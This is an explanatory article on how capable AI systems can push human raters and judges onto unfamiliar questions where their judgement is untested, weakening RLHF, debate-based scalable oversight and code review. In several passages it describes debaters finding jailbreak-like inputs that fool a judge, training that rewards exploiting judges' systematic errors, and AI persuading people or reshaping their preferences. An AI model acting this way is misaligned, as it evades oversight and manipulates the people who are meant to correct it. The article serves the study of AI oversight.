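# When Advanced AI Takes People Beyond What They Can Judge: Human Distribution Shift and Oversight

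## What does it mean for a person to be out of distribution?

Human distribution shift occurs when a person has to judge questions or situations unlike those that shaped and tested their judgement. The term extends an idea from machine learning, where a model that performs well on one range of inputs can fail badly on another. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train and check AI systems using people's judgements, such as which of two answers is better or whether a plan is safe. A capable system can lead those people to questions on which nobody has tested their judgement, either by accident or because its training rewarded it. Their judgements may then become unreliable, and the unreliable ones may not look any different.

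### Distributions and shifts

A *distribution* is a range of questions or situations together with how often each occurs. Suppose an engineer trains a program to report whether a photograph contains a bus, using ten thousand pictures of London streets in daylight. The program is 98% accurate on another thousand pictures from the same collection, but the same program is only 60% accurate on pictures of mountain roads at night. This change in the inputs is called *distribution shift*. The night pictures are *out of distribution* for the program because they are unlike the pictures it learned from, and the 98% figure measured its accuracy only on daytime pictures of London.

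Distribution shift can come from the questions a grader sees or from the answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, treats the two as separate distributions. The questions may be new, or stronger models may answer the same questions in ways the grader has never seen. Human graders face both kinds of shift. A teacher who has marked school algebra for decades may have to mark a new topic, or may have to mark algebra answers from an AI that writes far better than any pupil, even when it is wrong.

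Now put a person wholly in the program's place. A probate judge has settled disputed wills for thirty years, and higher courts have reviewed enough of her rulings to show that she is good at it. One morning a software copy of a dead man's mind applies to contest his will. She will probably have an opinion, perhaps a firm one. Her thirty years are weak evidence that the opinion is any good, since no ruling of hers ever turned on whether a copy of a man is the man, and no higher court ever had occasion to correct her about it. (In writing on AI oversight a *human judge* is seldom a lawyer. The phrase covers anyone whose answers or ratings developers use to train or check an AI system.)

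She may still be right, since being out of distribution only means that she has no track record on such cases. Unlike the bus program, people sometimes notice that a case is strange and feel confused, where a model would simply answer. Wei Dai makes this point in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, and he regards philosophical reasoning as the general but painfully slow way people handle unfamiliar inputs. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* raises the possibility that some concepts have no objectively correct extension to some unfamiliar cases. If so, it is hard to say what an error rate would measure in those cases.

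For the others, it matters which questions the error rate covers. The *natural distribution*, written μ, consists of the questions people ordinarily face. The *induced distribution*, written ν, consists of the questions people receive once developers have optimised an AI system or an oversight procedure. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, drew this distinction for one oversight method in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, and called the two "super different". Suppose a person errs on one in a hundred questions drawn from μ. If optimisation concentrates ν on those questions, the same person errs on nearly every question they receive, even though their accuracy on μ is still 99 per cent. Developers can observe ν by running the trained system and looking at the questions it produces, but they may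 not know μ at all.

### Three troubles under one name

Sometimes a model is out of distribution but the people judging it are not. Reed (2026), in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, records Irving's story about Sparrow, a model that Google DeepMind trained in about 2022. Its trainers had mostly taught it to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When they trained it on poetry too, it still behaved well on factual questions but wrote horrible racist poems. *Generalisation* is how a model behaves on cases unlike its training cases. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, uses "misgeneralisation" for incorrect behaviour under distribution shift and traces many safety failures to it. In Sparrow's case, any reader could still see what was wrong with the poems, mark them down and feed the marks back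 into training.

Work can also be hard to judge because it is very large or technical, which is a different problem from being out of distribution. A mathematician refereeing an eight-hundred-page proof knows what a valid step looks like and could check any single line, but she doesn't have time to check them all. An auditor with nine million ledger entries is in the same position, and so, roughly, is a manager reading code in a language she never learned, since she could learn it or hire someone who has. More hours, more colleagues or a good way of dividing the work would bring these questions within reach, because people have judged each kind of piece many times and found out afterwards whether they were right.

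Nobody has a tested way of judging the case of the copied mind, however long they take. In 2018, Dai offered his own example, in which you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May you shut the game down? May you do so if you save its state first? What if you save it but never intend to resume? Our intuitions give answers, but they formed on a narrow set of cases that included nothing like this. Dai pointed out that leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because if shutting it down is permissible, running it forever may waste resources that could have done more good elsewhere.

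These problems can arise whether or not a task has a clear test of success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task *crisp* if experts can verify success and reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though few could write down what makes it one. The paper's concern is *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light, though they had no good evidence for it.

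People can misjudge a task because it is unfamiliar, though they also have stubborn biases about familiar things. A single task can also be hard to judge for several reasons. Suppose an AI system proposes a pension law for a society in which people live to three hundred. The actuarial appendix is hard to check only because it is long, but people have no experience with the question of what the old would owe the young in such a society. Dividing that question into parts helps only if someone can judge the parts.

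### How human ratings train a model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to use human judgements to shape a model's behaviour. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to continue text. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. After many thousands of these comparisons, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would prefer and to express that prediction as a score. The reward model then scores the language model's new answers in place of a person, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers build a reward model because this loop runs far more often than any staff of raters could manage.

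A reward model can also go out of distribution, when the language model begins to write answers unlike any that people compared to train it. Developers address this by collecting comparisons of the new answers and retraining the reward model. This approach assumes that people can judge the new answers accurately.

The kind of mistakes raters make matters more than the number. Suppose each rating equals the true quality of an answer, plus a bias *b* that all the raters share, plus some noise specific to each rater. Averaging *n* independent ratings shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. An error like *b*, which goes in the same direction each time, is called a *systematic error*. For example, a hundred raters who all mistake fluent prose for sound reasoning are little better than one. According to UK AISI, an oversight procedure can overcome noise by taking enough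 samples, but it has to ask different questions to deal with systematic error.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that as AI progresses, systems can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expects RLHF to start failing at about the point where systems can do tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

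*Scalable oversight* is a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided, usually by having other AI systems help. In *debate*, the most important of these methods in the history of this subject, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to use one superhuman system to point out the flaws in another's output. Irving has described scalable oversight in general as speeding up a computation that is too large to carry out but is made of manageable components. Some of those components are human answers. This description fits the eight-hundred-page proof very well, but it fits Dai's game only if the argument about the creatures eventually reduces to questions that people can answer reliably.

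### Where the idea came from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and digital currency, has written about AI safety for many years. In 2018 he noted on the forum LessWrong that machine-learning systems have well-known trouble with distributional shift and with *adversarial examples* (inputs built or found by search to make a model fail). He argued that there seemed to be no reason to expect human values to be free of either problem. Even an AI system that served its users faithfully, he wrote, might give them so much power so quickly, or put them in such novel situations, that their values would no longer apply or would give essentially random answers. Other systems might do similar damage on purpose, on behalf of whoever stood to gain from changing people's minds.

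In the discussion that followed, Dai said he had thought of human failings as something like software bugs, bad behaviour in rare corner cases. The comparison had led him to think that people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. That is a much stronger claim, and some who replied thought the parallel with machine learning was weaker than it looks. Dai also asked why he seemed to be the first to publicise something so obvious. One reply was that others had discussed it, mostly under different names.

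Seven years later, the worry applied to a concrete proposal. UK AISI's post *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published on 8 May 2025, shares its title and most of its text with the paper by Buhl and colleagues. It sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The argument rests on several assumptions, including what UK AISI called "good human input", which means that human verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions the procedure actually sends to human judgement. A model that imitates human judgement decides the debates.

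Dai commented the same day that he feared such a system would drive the simulated humans out of distribution, "either gradually or suddenly, accidentally or intentionally". This covers both an unplanned drift towards stranger questions and a debater finding an odd input that works on the judge like a jailbreak, the kind of prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules. The model could stop answering as a person would, or it could imitate the person perfectly and reproduce a bad answer, because the person would also fail on that input. When another participant asked whether he had deployment in mind, Dai answered that his concern also covered the training of the debaters, when an actual human might get a type of question he had never considered. That human might give a confused answer, or might need philosophical reasoning and a lot of time. Dai also worried, apart from debate, that AI might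 speed up social and technological change beyond what people can handle.

Irving broadly agreed, and split the concern in two:

1. the general issue of "AGI/ASI driving humans out of distribution", where AGI and ASI stand for artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence;
2. a specific issue, namely "how assumptions about human data quality as used in debate will break down".

He promised a short document on this issue, about protocols that tolerate some human error. He conceded that the protocol will not be competitive if the questions on which people most need AI advice skew the distribution too far and the debaters cannot reach those questions by building on human answers to familiar ones. A safe method is *competitive* if it keeps enough capability that developers would not choose an unsafe one instead. Dai replied that this was exactly his concern.

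One participant in the thread thought the two issues should be kept separate. They distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only deliberate about what they want, and put ethics and decision theory in the second group. On that view, humanity might well lose most of the value of the future by deliberating badly, but this has no bearing on whether debate works in the technical sense. That is a fair objection to expecting one oversight protocol to handle all of philosophy, but it doesn't resolve Irving's general issue, which is the subject here and arises in other places besides debate. A person can be out of distribution when no debate is in progress and no one is collecting ratings, because the world has changed faster than their judgement could.

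## How well do people judge what lies outside their experience?

Commenters on Wei Dai's 2018 post carefully disputed his claim that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs. None denied that people sometimes judge badly, but there was disagreement about how wide a range of situations ordinary good sense covers and whether people can tell when they have left that range.

### Can people tell when a case is strange?

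Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, was among those who doubted the analogy with machine learning. He expected people's quick, intuitive judgements about values (*System 1* in psychology) to be horribly wrong anywhere outside present-day environments. He was less sure that slow, explicit reasoning (*System 2*) would fail, because a person who reasons explicitly has some idea of what they know and should be able to detect a misleading input. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the environment in which humans evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on adversarial examples very close to its training data.

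This is good evidence, but explicit reasoning has its best record on new questions whose answers can be tested. The first engineers to build in steel were far outside anything their ancestors knew, but some of their bridges fell down, and they learned from the failures. The probate judge who rules on a copied mind gets no comparable sign that the ruling was wrong.

Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually converge on correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he thought it could be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would ever converge. He also suggested that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments are adversarial examples for System 2. Shah said he agreed on balance, though the historical record made the case less obvious to him.

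Dai acknowledged that people have a safety mechanism. They feel confused when the two systems disagree, so each system serves as a check on the other. But both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true and reasons their way to it, or one can produce such strong confidence that it overrides the other. Even when people notice that they are confused about their own values, they may not know what the safe course is. Dai thought the mechanism often protects people from one another but would probably fail under heavier optimisation. He cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which human persuaders had already defeated it.

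Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF and was then at OpenAI, asked what the analogy between people and machine-learning systems added to the fact that people behave badly on some inputs, which he accepted. He also thought it much harder to deliberate correctly than to manipulate someone's values. But he thought the available remedies were quite different from those for security holes in a machine-learning system. That view is understandable, because developers can't retrain a human judge on a million doctored pictures as they can a classifier.

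Dai answered that the analogy had changed how much bad behaviour he expected. Anyone who expects only rare bugs can reasonably leave people in charge and deal with the bugs as they appear. Dai thinks people deserve far less trust, and that an AI system may do harm by moving them even slightly beyond their experience. So the dispute is largely about the size and shape of the region where people judge well, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

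### Wrong by what standard?

Another participant doubted that values could have adversarial examples. When a classifier calls a school bus an ostrich, people can supply the right answer. But when a person uses their values to rank two alien situations, it is hard to see what the ranking gets wrong, because those values were supposed to be the standard. This participant also expected to feel indifferent between two such situations rather than rank them at random.

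Dai admitted that he had no formal account. He suggested that our values apply to high-level mental models of a situation and not directly to physical reality, so when a situation is too alien, we fail to build the model and have nothing to evaluate. He also thought that a value someone learned in childhood about familiar situations is less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking their brain, and that a random extrapolation looks more like the second. His most down-to-earth example was ineffective charities, which may win donations by exploiting the part of the mind that estimates how much donors are helping. The standard in this case is clear enough, because the donor wanted to help people and the donation failed to do that.

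A later comment framed the objection as a dilemma. Either our values fail in situations we could never identify, and the problem is hopeless, or we can identify those situations, and our complete values were never vulnerable to the problem. This overlooks how long it can take to recognise a mistake. Someone may recognise one ten years after acting on it, but a developer who trains a model on that person's judgement needs the judgement to be correct at the time of training.

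### Pictures that fool people

Vision is the field where researchers have come closest to attacking human judgement as they would attack a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) started with photographs of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages. They searched for small changes to the pixels that would make ten image-recognition networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. They couldn't run this search on a brain, so they relied on the tendency of pictures that fool several networks to fool others too. They also added a layer to each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Then they showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed every picture with a burst of random patterns, and asked them to press one of two buttons.

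Any added noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so the experimenters also tested pictures with the same pattern of changes turned upside down. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the targeted pictures than on those with the upside-down pattern, and 29 of 35 were less accurate on the targeted pictures than on clean ones. In another condition, neither button was correct. For example, a viewer might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that the experimenters had altered towards "dog". People picked the targeted animal more often than chance.

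With no time limit, people generally saw what was really there. In the aeroplane condition, the bias was statistically significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. Both findings fit Shah's view that slower thought protects people, but Elsayed and colleagues gave two possible explanations. Viewers with more time may be more robust because the brain's feedback connections have time to work. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures, which researchers can't find by searching with artificial networks that lack such connections.

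*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) then removed the time limit. People saw two almost identical versions of one photograph, which stayed on the screen until they chose the one that looked more like a cat (or some other target). In one experiment, the photograph showed something other than the target. One version had changes that pushed the networks towards the target, and the other had the same changes flipped left to right. The smallest changes altered no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. Across three experiments with about 390 people each, people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks', and the 95% intervals for the bias fell between 3 and 7 percentage points.

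That effect is small, and it arose because people had almost nothing else to go on. They were asked which of two trucks was more cat-like, so a faint influence could tip their answer without making them mistake either truck for a cat. Raters may be in a similar position when they compare two AI answers and have no real grounds for preferring either.

Other researchers doubt that human and machine vision share these weaknesses much. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports a reanalysis and five experiments on various adversarial images, which found weak agreement between people and networks that varied greatly between participants and between images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, in which people chose from a short list the label that fitted some superficial feature, such as a colour. When the experimenters controlled for such design details,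 agreement fell to near chance.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) gives Dai the most support. It compared small image changes found using ordinary neural networks with changes of the same size found using networks trained to resist adversarial changes. The first kind barely affected what human viewers reported seeing, as most people had assumed, but the second kind strongly disrupted their reports and could steer them towards a category the experimenters had picked beforehand. The researchers suggest that near any image there are "wormholes" into quite different perceptions. If so, people had looked robust partly because earlier methods were poor at finding the changes that affect them.

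These pictures were all slight variations on ordinary photographs, so we can't learn from them how people judge questions that nobody has met before. They are relevant to the shape of Dai's region because they show that, in vision at least, failures can occur close to familiar inputs, and a better search finds more of them. This is only weak evidence about moral or technical judgement, where a person has time to reason and can ask a colleague.

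It is also unclear who decides that a viewer is wrong. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled hurried viewers because unhurried viewers still saw the original object. They warned that anyone trying to fool unhurried viewers will need a better source of truth than human labels. The participant who asked how a value system could be wrong about itself had raised the same problem.

### Moral puzzles and skilled persuaders

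Even people who reason about morality for a living are swayed by how a moral problem is presented. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers and other academics in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They varied the order in which participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. They also asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Order and wording shifted the philosophers' verdicts at least as much as those of the other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues or among those who said they already held a stable opinion. Imposing a delay and encouraging participants to think about other ways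 of describing the case did not help either.

This is awkward for Shah's view, because these people were using System 2 and a fair number of them knew the puzzle well. The experiment does have limits. It shows that something irrelevant changed a verdict, but not which verdict was mistaken. The delay was also very short compared with the years of argument over which a philosopher may change their mind. Trolley cases are familiar to philosophers, but as with Dai's cases, no later outcome shows who was right. Long familiarity with that kind of question evidently doesn't make someone's answers steady.

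In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from UK AISI and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Dai was speculating in 2018 when he wrote about optimisation stronger than other humans could apply, but it now exists on these two tasks.

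Giving to charity is familiar, however, and a donor whom an AI system has persuaded may have made an excellent decision. The amount raised measures how far people move, whether or not they move in the right direction. A direct test of Dai's fear would use questions with known answers that the listeners couldn't check, and compare how often they accept strong arguments for the true answer and for the false one.

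### Philosophy as the slow way out

Dai's own answer to unfamiliar questions is philosophy, which he describes in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* as what we do when we have no established method for answering a question. He claims only that we seem to have no reason to think there are problems it can't solve. But philosophy is slow. An individual has little chance of reaching justified confidence on many philosophical problems in a lifetime of work, and humanity has worked on some of them for hundreds or thousands of years without a final answer.

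He compares philosophy to a *general Turing machine*, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, ordinarily gives its answer and halts, but a general Turing machine can go back and edit what it has written. It solves a problem if, after some finite time, its answer is correct and never changes again, even if the machine runs forever. Someone reading the tape cannot tell whether the current answer is final or will later change.

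One commenter said that philosophers agreed for about 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. The commenter was arguing that consensus is a poor sign of truth, and that philosophy may be no worse than physics at finding answers even though physicists agree more readily. The example also applies to AI oversight. If philosophers could agree on a wrong answer for that long, a panel of judges who all agree about an AI system's answer after a week of discussion may also be wrong.

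Other commenters rejected the description of philosophy as a problem solver. One argued that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out manageable pieces for a science to work on, but bad at finding answers. Another replied that philosophy is the parent discipline and physics is a part of it that people understood well enough to separate, so the successes of physics count as successes of philosophy. Much of this disagreement is about what "philosophy" means. On either account, people got reliable answers once someone found a trustworthy way to check them, and finding one took a very long time.

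Dai concluded that because philosophy is so slow, people should use it to find faster methods, as they did when they worked out how to do science instead of settling each scientific question by philosophical argument. The next step would be to understand philosophical reasoning itself. One sceptic asked why the more abstract problem should be any easier, and compared the plan to someone who can't follow mathematics deciding to work on metamathematics instead. Dai did not claim that the plan would succeed in time, but described it as having a small chance of a large benefit.

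One commenter objected that ordinary probabilistic reasoning explains the feeling of confusion, which Dai treats as a sign that people can notice strange inputs. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times and then lands tails. Someone who was nearly certain that it always lands heads must now spread their belief over more possibilities, and their discomfort prompts them to explore before betting again. This explanation is plausible for coins but covers less of the copied-mind case, where the judge observes nothing surprising and can go on feeling certain.

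Another commenter argued that philosophers rely on intuitions because they have found they cannot do without them, not because they think intuitions especially reliable. If so, the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found affect the intuitions that the slow method starts from. Longer argument may remove these effects, but nobody has run that experiment for long enough to know. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is similarly cautious about research that resembles philosophy or futurism, because it is harder to evaluate than other science and the human track record in it looks worse.

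### People as supervisors

Most people who supervise AI systems work under far worse conditions than a philosopher in a study. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from UK AISI, point out that developers depend on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing a finished system and watching it work, and yet have hardly examined the psychology of those judgements. They identify five bottlenecks:

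- judgements that are biased and shift with the context
- values that differ from person to person and are in dispute
- too little attention for the volume of work
- weakness at *counterfactual reasoning*, which means working out what would have happened otherwise
- checking that goes only as far as the supervisor's own expertise

More staff and better training would ease the shortages of attention and expertise, at least where the expertise exists. They would help much less with counterfactual reasoning, which people mostly have to rely on when a situation has never occurred. Context-sensitive judgement poses a different problem, because the distortions are subtle and everyone may share them. In a proposal for a 2026 workshop, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and others list some that psychologists have studied for decades. An irrelevant third option can change which of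 two others people prefer. An arbitrary number can pull their estimates towards it, and people often stop searching at the first option that seems good enough. Researchers have rarely checked how these effects work when people judge long passages of free text, as raters of language models do.

Shah's defence also assumes that the supervisor is paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the supervisor of an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, has to keep track of its written reasoning, plans, choice and use of tools, and output. People who supervise automation tend to grow complacent, and when mentally overloaded they fall back on quick shortcuts, so they may miss a strange case that slower reasoning could have caught. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, raises the related worry that auditors find it hard to stay alert for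 rare failures when nearly all the work they check is fine.

Telling people to slow down may not fix this. AISI lists as an open question whether more time to reflect helps or hurts, since slower raters produce less training data. The best policy in theory is to decide quickly on very easy choices and also on very hard ones, where further thought gains little. AISI asks whether people do this when they judge AI outputs. To do it, a rater would first have to recognise how hard the choice is. AISI also asks whether trainers should give more weight to raters who express more confidence, which can make the combined estimate more precise if those raters are also more accurate. Dai and Shah disagreed about whether confidence tracks accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

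The agenda defines its problems by assuming that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if the rater can't see it yet. That is reasonable for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. But for the copied mind, or the creatures in Dai's game, an experimenter would have no correct answers to check the raters' judgments against.

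## How do capable AI systems move people onto unfamiliar ground?

People who supervise AI systems today mostly judge computer code, research papers and chatbot answers, which look much like things people have judged before. Capable systems can still put them in situations where nobody has tested their judgement. A system may do work that is harder than anything its reviewers have done, or produce so much that they stop reading it and fall out of practice. It may also speed up change in the wider world, or change the people whose opinions developers will later ask for. These problems can arise without debate between AI systems or training that selects for judges' mistakes, though both can make them worse.

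### Harder work

When an AI system does a task that would take a person an hour, the supervisor can usually follow what it did. When it takes on a project that lasts weeks, the supervisor has to judge many choices they never saw it make, such as which ideas it dropped and which data it relied on. If the project involves a problem that nobody in the field has solved, the supervisor also has no earlier answer to compare with the new one. Their experience with older work still helps, but they don't know how much.

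Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came close to testing this. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the findings. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect distribution shift in models that work on tables of data. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

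The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and abandoned them too early. In the paper on distribution shift, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A repeat of that experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

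So in this case the judges could still assess the work. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the faults they described are plain enough that this probably made little difference.

These judges were unusually well placed, however, because they had spent months on the same question that the agent spent six days on. The method only works where people have already done that work. Careful grading also took days per paper, so the experiment covered only two. Most reviewers know much less about what they are reading. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again, even though people wrote them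 on subjects the field knew well.

Research can also be hard to judge because of how an AI writes it up. The agents' first versions were so hard to read that the experimenters asked for a more accessible rewrite, and one grader still found the result "dense and heavily hedged". The ideas themselves need not be deep. Reviewers who have learned to read human papers have some sense of where the weak points usually are, but that sense may not help them when an AI buries those points in qualifications.

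In open-ended AI research, the claim that outputs will become too difficult for expert reviewers to judge is still a prediction. The experiment gives some reason to take it seriously, because reviewers needed a lot of preparation to reach a confident verdict even when the work was bad. A better system would make fewer obvious mistakes, and its reviewers would need to know at least as much to find the ones that remained.

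### More output than people can read

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect AI to produce more work than people can oversee long before it produces work that experts can't understand. AI makes work easier to produce, and the number of reviewers grows more slowly than the work, so each reviewer approves more of it unread. Over time, people who neither do the work nor read it closely become less familiar with it and less able to recognise something odd.

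The most detailed numbers come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

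The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

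Percentages don't show how much the number of pull requests grew. For every 100 that the company used to handle, 11 had no human reviewer and 39 had a written comment. On the later figures, it handled 310, of which about 99 had no human reviewer and about 65 had a written comment. People were reviewing more than before, but the number of pull requests with no human reviewer grew about ninefold.

It is less clear whether this did any harm. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had a public target and no limits on AI spending, so it may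 not be typical.

Other evidence suggests that thin review extends beyond one firm. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 per cent of the merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment. AI review may not relieve the pressure on people either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed developers, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. The interviews suggested that developers turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

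A programmer with a large amount of ordinary code to review is like an auditor with nine million ledger entries. There is too much to check, but the material is familiar. Volume leads to human distribution shift when people lose practice, because the range of questions they can judge well shrinks. Someone can then be out of distribution on a question they would have answered correctly five years earlier.

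*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the cases left to the operator are the rare ones that need the most skill. For the same reason, beginners may never build up the knowledge they would need to step in. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a programming language they don't know. Developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

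That work is a position paper that gathers other people's findings instead of testing the claim itself. Some support comes from randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without a significant average gain in efficiency. This shows people failing to acquire a skill, not experienced reviewers losing one they had. The study of the software company did not measure skill.

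People inside the AI companies describe something similar. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as roon said they had no real choice but to have another copy of the model read a model's output, and thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who build some of the most capable systems and would need to notice problems in them.

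On this evidence, people are reviewing a shrinking share of what AI produces, at least in software. There is early evidence that AI use stops people from learning the skills that review depends on. The idea that out-of-practice reviewers will then miss strange and dangerous cases is still mostly an inference from older kinds of automation.

### A changed world

People can also find themselves on unfamiliar ground when every AI system does exactly what its user asked. If a biotechnology firm asked for a longevity treatment and got one, Parliament could have to write the pension law for people who live to three hundred, even though nobody had disobeyed an instruction or approved a plan without reading it.

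Norms usually develop slowly. Someone tries a new thing, other people object, a few disputes reach the courts, and eventually most people share a rough sense of what is acceptable. Wei Dai worried in 2018 that AI might produce new situations faster than norms can develop. He accepted that new technologies and addictions would arrive without AI, but he was concerned that AI would by default speed up the technologies more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them. Some of the new options, such as more powerful versions of video games and social media, might also be irresistible to one part of a person's motivation.

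The AI industry already offers a small example. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, issued a statement opposing any system that could copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. The signatories presumably assumed that whoever approved the work would understand it. Two years later Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development. On the company's scale, this means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this person need not understand the result, and argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. A company could therefore follow the wording of the 2024 statement even when doing so no longer served most of its purpose.

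US regulators expect banks to document and check the mathematical models they rely on. In 2026 the regulators revised their guidance on this and left out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". That may well have been sensible, since rules written too early are often bad, but it means that one of the most mature systems for checking models does not currently cover the newest kind.

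Both examples are about professional rules, which are much easier to rewrite than moral ideas. They show that AI can change a practice faster than the people responsible for it adjust their rules. They are not evidence that anyone's values have failed in the way Dai feared, so that part of the argument remains a prediction. It will be hard to test even if it comes true, because people would have to use values that had changed along with their society to judge how well it had adapted.

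### Changed people

Suppose developers test a group of raters, find their judgement good, and keep consulting them for years. If the raters talk to AI systems every day during that time, they may come to want and believe different things. The developers would then be relying on a test done before the raters changed.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the standard model of decision-making in AI, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function* that scores every step. The system looks for a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

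The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The same action can therefore score well or badly depending on which θ's reward function is used to evaluate it.

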